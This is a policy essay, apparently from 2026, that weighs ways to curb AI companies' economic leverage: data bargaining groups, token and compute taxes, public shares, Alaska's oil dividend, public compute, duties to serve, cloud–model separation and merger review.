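The supply of new open-weight models is also uncertain. Developers can stop publishing them at any time, and governments can restrict them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not join other companies in signing a letter defending open models. It said it had never advocated a ban but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", according to Willison (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. If open-weight developers rely on it to keep up, a crackdown could widen the four-month gap.

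### Collective bargaining over data

People also supply AI companies with information, such as newspaper articles, research and records of how they use a product. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition tends to push its price towards zero. Vincent and colleagues propose that people who produce it should pool their rights and let a trusted organisation bargain for them. The organisation could withhold permission to use new material until an AI company agreed to pay, report how it used the data or accept limits on its products.

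Almost all publishers would have to join a bargaining group for it to have much leverage, because one publisher's articles can often replace another's. Suppose an AI company would gain 100 from the work of 1,000 publishers. If 600 of them join but the other 400 can supply 90 of that value, the group has only 10 to bargain over and gets 5 under an equal split. If 950 join and the other 50 can supply only 40, the group has 60 to bargain over and gets 30.

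The stronger the group becomes, the more an individual publisher can gain by leaving. While the 950 members hold out, the other 50 publishers could sell their work for 20, or 0.4 each. Each member would get only about 0.03 even if the group's talks succeeded.

The group could reduce this temptation by requiring members to give it exclusive rights, so that none could make a separate deal. Vincent and colleagues recommend bargaining across whole industries and publishing material in ways that stop companies from taking it without permission. They also want governments to confirm that such groups would not break antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing on prices. None of this would force outsiders to join. A law requiring companies to license all training data would help more, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad. The group also could not withhold material that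 companies had already copied.

Employees may find it easier to organise because they already work together. In May 2026, workers at Meta began a petition against a programme that records their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI, and more than 1,600 had signed by mid-June, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). If such recordings help AI do their jobs, withholding them would also help the workers keep the leverage their labour gives them. But Meta laid off around 10 per cent of its workforce that May, which gave workers a reason not to speak out or refuse.

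## Taxes, public ownership and duties to serve

Workers and customers can put pressure on AI firms only while the firms need them. Legislators have proposed replacing some of that leverage with taxes on AI, public ownership of AI companies and rules about whom the companies must serve. Many of these proposals would give people income, but that income gives them no leverage if someone else can stop it. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. A payment that depends on a government's goodwill could therefore disappear just when people needed it.

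### Income and leverage

In the opening section's example, the economy produced 100 with the citizens' work, the state's machines could produce 90 without it, and the citizens got 5. Suppose the state also pays them 20 from a tax on the machines. They then have 25, but in a dispute the state can stop the payment and leave them with nothing.

Suppose instead that the citizens own machines that produce 20, and that nobody can take these away. Their outside option is now 20, and the state's falls to 70. Agreement adds 10, which the two sides split, so the citizens get 25, the same income as before. But during a dispute they still have 20 to live on.

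The table compares the main proposals by who could revoke them, whether firms could avoid them by relocating, and what citizens could then withhold. Revocation matters for the link from citizens to the state, and relocation matters for the link from the state to the firms.

| Proposal | Who could revoke it | Could firms avoid it by moving? | What citizens could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Legislature | Often, by shifting profits abroad | Only their votes |
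| Token tax | Legislature | Hardly, because it follows the customer | Only their votes |
| Compute tax | Legislature | Yes, by building the next data centre abroad | Only their votes |
| Public fund with voting shares | Legislature | Partly | The fund's votes, if citizens control its managers |
| Shares held by each citizen | Legislature, against the owners' resistance | Partly | Shareholder votes, if people organise |
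| Public compute | Government that pays for it | No | Computing time, if an independent body runs it |
| Duty to serve | Legislature or regulator | Not for customers in the country | Nothing new, but firms could withhold less |
| Separate cloud and model companies | Legislature | Not if they want to sell in the country | Nothing new, but firms could withhold less |

A legislature could adopt any of these measures without the firms' consent, although the firms would lobby against many of them. A voluntary fund would exist only if the firms agreed to set it up.

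### Taxes on profits

Governments usually tax companies on their profits, so OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are not profitable, pay no federal corporate income tax (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia do make large profits, but they received a combined $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Bonus depreciation, for example, lets a company deduct the cost of new equipment immediately instead of over several years, so a company that keeps buying chips can keep postponing much of its tax.

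Profit taxes might raise little even if AI took over much of the economy. Goldstein and Salib imagine that by 2045 four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition has cut their profit margins to about 1 per cent. At the present federal rate of 21 per cent, a tax on their combined profits of $400 billion would raise $84 billion. A 10 per cent tax on their revenue would raise $4 trillion if sales held up. The companies could not pay that from their profits, so they would have to raise prices, and customers would bear most of the cost.

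Tax reform could also protect the leverage people get from their work. Suppose a worker costs a company 100 in wages and 10 in payroll tax, while a machine that does the same job costs 105. The company buys the machine, although the worker is cheaper before tax. If the government taxed both equally, the worker would keep the job, and the ability to strike, until machines cost less than 100 before tax. Bell and Korinek recommend this kind of reform, but it would only delay replacement if machines kept getting cheaper.

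### How a token tax would work

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that developers pay a tax equal to a percentage of what they charge for the tokens their models process. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model. Small companies would be exempt. AI services sold between businesses would also be exempt, because the tax is meant to fall on final consumption.

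The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's figures and report the tax due. It would have three methods, and would move down the list if one failed:

1. In a black-box audit, it would verify the number of tokens from usage records and the model's visible outputs.
2. Under a norm rate, it would charge for the number of tokens that a model of that type typically uses. Norway has used norm-based taxes against tax evasion.
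3. In a white-box audit, the developer would have to show outside auditors how the model generated its answers.

Researchers have not yet made black-box audits or norm rates reliable, so for now the tax would require white-box audits. Developers could object that these audits would expose their trade secrets. They would also have ways to cheat, since software can divide the same text into tokens in several ways and models produce reasoning that customers never see. A developer could also answer customers with a cheaper model than the one it reported.

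If the tax were a share of each bill, officials could rely more on ordinary sales audits. But many people pay a flat monthly fee for AI or use a free service with advertisements, so there is no price per token to tax.

Relying on cloud companies for enforcement would make the government more dependent on them. Google would be checking its own AI laboratory, and Amazon would be checking Anthropic, which pays it for compute. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines would have no cloud company to check them. The position paper suggests an international register of advanced chips and monitoring through the hardware. These might make it possible to check those companies too, but a government could also use them to find out which of its opponents had access to a lot of compute.

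A company could not avoid the tax by moving a data centre, because it would still owe the tax wherever its customers were. A small country might still give way if the United States threatened tariffs, as it has over digital services taxes. The position paper therefore recommends that countries act together.

### What a levy would raise

Press reports from 2026 put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $135 billion. These figures are unaudited and scaled up to a full year from a shorter period. A 10 per cent levy on that revenue would raise $13.5 billion a year, or about $40 for each US resident.

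The actual yield would probably be lower, because some customers are abroad, many are businesses that a token tax might exempt, and others would buy less at a higher price. A 10 per cent levy would have to apply to about $3.4 trillion of revenue, 25 times the present figure, to pay every resident $1,000 a year.

A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026 would set lower rates. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would owe the greater of 2 per cent of the value of their tokens and 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent. Three per cent of $135 billion is about $4 billion, or $12 a person. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* quotes Greg Casar, one of the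 bill's sponsors, arguing that this kind of tax works even if employers dismiss workers before AI companies make a profit.

The bill would spend the money on jobs in construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. Unlike people living on a government payment, people in those jobs could strike. Their strikes would matter only if others needed the work, and Congress could still end the programme.

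Forty-one senators can block most bills, but companies would need more allies than that to block a tax, because the Senate can pass taxes by a simple majority through its budget process. A later Congress could repeal the tax just as easily. In an October 2026 poll that Ramzanali cites, 64 per cent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies.

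### Taxes on compute

A government could instead tax computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. FLOPs may be easier to audit than tokens, but they are a poor measure of the work AI replaces. In the position paper's example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer halves the computation needed to produce the same code, the FLOP tax also falls by half, although the model replaces as much human work as before.

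In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) nevertheless favour taxing hardware. In their model, production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and mental work, which people or AI software can do. Once software can do all the essential mental work, companies can copy it onto every suitable machine. Software is then abundant and machines are scarce, so nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. A tax on software income eventually has almost no effect, whereas a tax on compute and robots remains effective.

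The model may underestimate the token tax, because a surcharge on a customer's whole bill also taxes the part that pays for the developer's rented chips. Growiec and colleagues themselves expect that a token tax could at first reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since even fewer people own AI software than own other capital.

Compute is easier to move than customers, so a national compute tax would encourage companies to build elsewhere. Land cannot move, but Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of all income, so taxing them might raise little. Electricity is easy to meter, and Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, describes a proposed tax that would rise with a data centre's energy use. A company could still avoid it by building its next site in another country.

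Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan in which countries would agree to cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them and share the proceeds among citizens. Companies would have to pay before building, which would make the charge harder to evade. Governments could also withhold permits. But by limiting supply, the cap would raise the value of existing machines, and any country that refused to join could attract the excluded projects.

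### Public shares in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each of the largest AI companies. The Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million of yearly AI sales. Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. Paying out 5 per cent of that each year would give every American a little over $1,000.

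Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly describes the yearly payment as monthly in its headline, but its criticism of the $7 trillion estimate is fair. The estimate relies on current share prices, which the bill would probably lower. If they fell by half, the yearly payment would be about $500. Sanders argues that taxpayers could not lose money in a crash. This is true in the sense that they would not have bought the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income.

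Because the fund would hold voting shares, the state could block a company's decisions. This would give the state much more leverage over the firms than a tax does, but citizens would not control it directly. The president would appoint the seven commissioners who vote the shares. Up to four could belong to one party, so one party could hold a majority on the commission and direct half the votes in nearly every large AI company. Fixed five-year terms would slow a takeover of the commission but would not rule it out.

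Senators from both parties have objected to government stakes. *Government stakes in AI* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes Angus King, who sees a conflict of interest when the government regulates a company whose profits it shares. Tim Kaine worries that officials would favour such a company when awarding contracts. The dividends could also make the government less dependent on taxpayers, as oil income does in a rentier state.

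OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. If companies contributed voluntarily, they could offer non-voting shares, which would give the public an income but no say in the companies' decisions.

Growiec and colleagues prefer a version called universal basic capital, in which each person has a right to part of the income from capital. People could not sell this right, because otherwise many would, and ownership would become concentrated again. Their payments would rise automatically with the income from machines. If the state instead taxed private owners and paid out the money, the owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. One proposal they cite bases each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

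Individual holdings might also be harder to take away. A legislature can quietly reduce a payment in its budget, whereas confiscating every voter's shares would provoke open opposition. But one person's votes in a company would have almost no influence unless people had an organisation through which to vote together.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a public investment fund since 1982. Voters approved the fund in 1976 in a constitutional amendment that reserves part of the state's oil revenue for it. The constitution protects the money in the fund but does not guarantee the dividend.

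For decades the dividend's popularity protected it. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government services, and about 83 per cent said no. But after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which cut it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he could do this, because the legislature must approve the dividend each year like other spending.

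Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising much larger dividends. The legislature did not pay what he had promised. Residents received $3,284 in 2022, including a payment towards energy costs, but only $1,000 in 2025.

Alaskans could vote against politicians who reduced the dividend, and no government has abolished it. But they could not count on a particular amount, even though the fund remained intact. An AI fund whose dividend depended on an annual budget would have the same weakness. Writing the payment formula into a constitution would make the dividend harder to cut, but it would also make the formula harder to correct if the fund lost much of its value.

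### Public compute

A government could also own some of the computing hardware. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues for a public cloud that would compete with private ones and offer researchers affordable access. Existing public programmes have a tiny amount of compute compared with the hyperscalers. The table compares them with Google, which had the equivalent of 5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

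| Programme | Stage | Approximate size | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Began in 2024 | A few thousand H100-equivalents at the start | About 0.1% |
| CalCompute, California | A 2025 law ordered a plan by January 2027 | No machines under that law | None |
| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | Opened in 2025 | 24,000 H100-class chips | 0.5% |
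| EU AI gigafactories | Plan announced in 2025 for up to five sites | 100,000 advanced chips each | 10% if each chip equals one H100 |

The gigafactories' chips would be faster than H100s, so 10 per cent understates their size, but Google has also been adding capacity.

A public computing system can be useful without matching Google's. A tax office that could run an open-weight model on public machines could keep working if its usual supplier cut it off. Having this alternative strengthens the state's bargaining position with the firms, provided the public programme is independent of them. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a programme that rents its capacity from the large cloud companies could strengthen those companies further. The American pilot relies partly on contributions from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

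Goldstein and Salib doubt that public competitors would achieve much, because private investors are already spending enormous sums on the same scarce engineers and chips. Government money might simply replace private money. They would support a public project with a specific goal that private investors were neglecting.

Public ownership also removes a possible check on the state, because no cloud company can refuse to serve a ministry that uses its own machines to monitor citizens. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofit groups and the government would own together. If the other owners could outvote the government, they could deny it computing time for surveillance, though the government might still stop funding them.

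### Duties to serve

American antitrust law gives customers little protection if a company refuses to deal with them. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a case in which internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because AT&T had no duty to sell to them wholesale at all.

Narechania and Sitaraman would create such a duty in advance, as legislators did for railways and telephone companies. Cloud companies would have to accept all customers, publish their prices and charge similar customers the same. They could not give their own AI businesses better terms than they give rivals. A regulator might also set the prices. These rules would reduce the firms' leverage over any government or company that rents compute.

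Equal treatment is harder to define in a shortage. If customers want 150 units of compute and a company has only 100, it could give each customer two-thirds of what they asked for, or raise the price for everyone until demand fell to 100. Both methods treat customers alike, but the higher price would exclude schools and small firms first.

A strict duty to serve could also give the state more power over citizens. It might have prevented Microsoft from withdrawing services that an Israeli military unit used for surveillance, or Anthropic from refusing to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Legislators could allow refusals on grounds of safety or human rights, but the effect would depend on who interpreted the exception. If the companies interpreted it, they would keep much of their present discretion. If the government did, it could order them to serve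 its own agencies. An independent court would be a better judge, but a hospital that had lost its service could not wait long for a ruling.

Common technical standards would reduce leverage without forcing anyone to serve a particular customer. In the earlier example, a ministry's cloud supplier could claim 22.5, largely because moving to a rival would cost the ministry 40. If common standards cut that cost to 10, the supplier could claim only 7.5.

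### Separating clouds from models

A company that rents compute to its competitors has an incentive to favour its own models. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest prohibiting cloud companies from running model businesses. They cite an American law of 1906 that stopped railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. A regulator can easily check whether Google owns an AI laboratory, but would find it much harder to prove that Google gave that laboratory better service than Anthropic. Sanders's bill would also force companies to split off their AI businesses and forbid those businesses from sharing staff or finance with the rest of the company.

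Separation could slow investment. Google pays for much of its compute with income from search and advertising, while an independent AI company would have to borrow more, perhaps at the high rates that some neoclouds face. Owning several parts of the supply chain can also increase competition. Goldstein and Salib give the example of Google's chips, which compete with Nvidia's.

After a separation, the cloud companies would still own their machines and could still threaten to build elsewhere. But they would disagree with AI developers more often. For example, developers would support a government that wanted to hold down the rent for compute.

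### The case for waiting

Goldstein and Salib argue that utility-style regulation would be a disaster for AI models. A regulator that controls prices and quality has to judge which improvements are worth paying for, and even leading researchers disagree about how AI will develop. Temporary market power may also be useful, because companies invest more in new ideas if they can profit from them before rivals catch up. If AI models did turn out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib think the best response might be to do nothing for now.

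Their argument applies less well to a duty to offer cloud computing on equal terms, since a regulator can require equal terms without choosing between models. Narechania and Sitaraman add that such duties can encourage innovation, as they did when they let internet businesses reach customers over telephone networks owned by others. They also warn that companies will have more power to block regulation if governments wait.

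Acting early does not prevent regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency for AI compute would need experts, many of whom would have worked for the hyperscalers or hope to do so later. It would also rely on those companies for much of its information. Complicated rules could also protect large firms, which can afford compliance departments that a new competitor cannot.

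### Merger control

Authorities can stop concentration from increasing by blocking mergers, but a purchase of CoreWeave by Microsoft might not cause concern by the usual measure. It would raise the concentration index for AI compute by about 140 points, to between 1,380 and 1,520, and give Microsoft about 21.5 per cent of the market. Under their 2023 guidelines, American authorities presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points and either takes the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 per cent of the market.

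The authorities could reach a different result by counting only compute that companies rent to others. This would exclude Meta's machines and give the remaining companies larger shares. The outcome of the case could therefore depend on how the market is defined, and the companies would hire economists to argue for the wider definition.

The index also misses purchases of customers. SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor added almost nothing to its share of compute, yet it led OpenAI to withdraw its models from Cursor. Long contracts can create similar ties without a merger, so blocking purchases would not stop Anthropic from committing to rent chips for years from Google, one of its main competitors.
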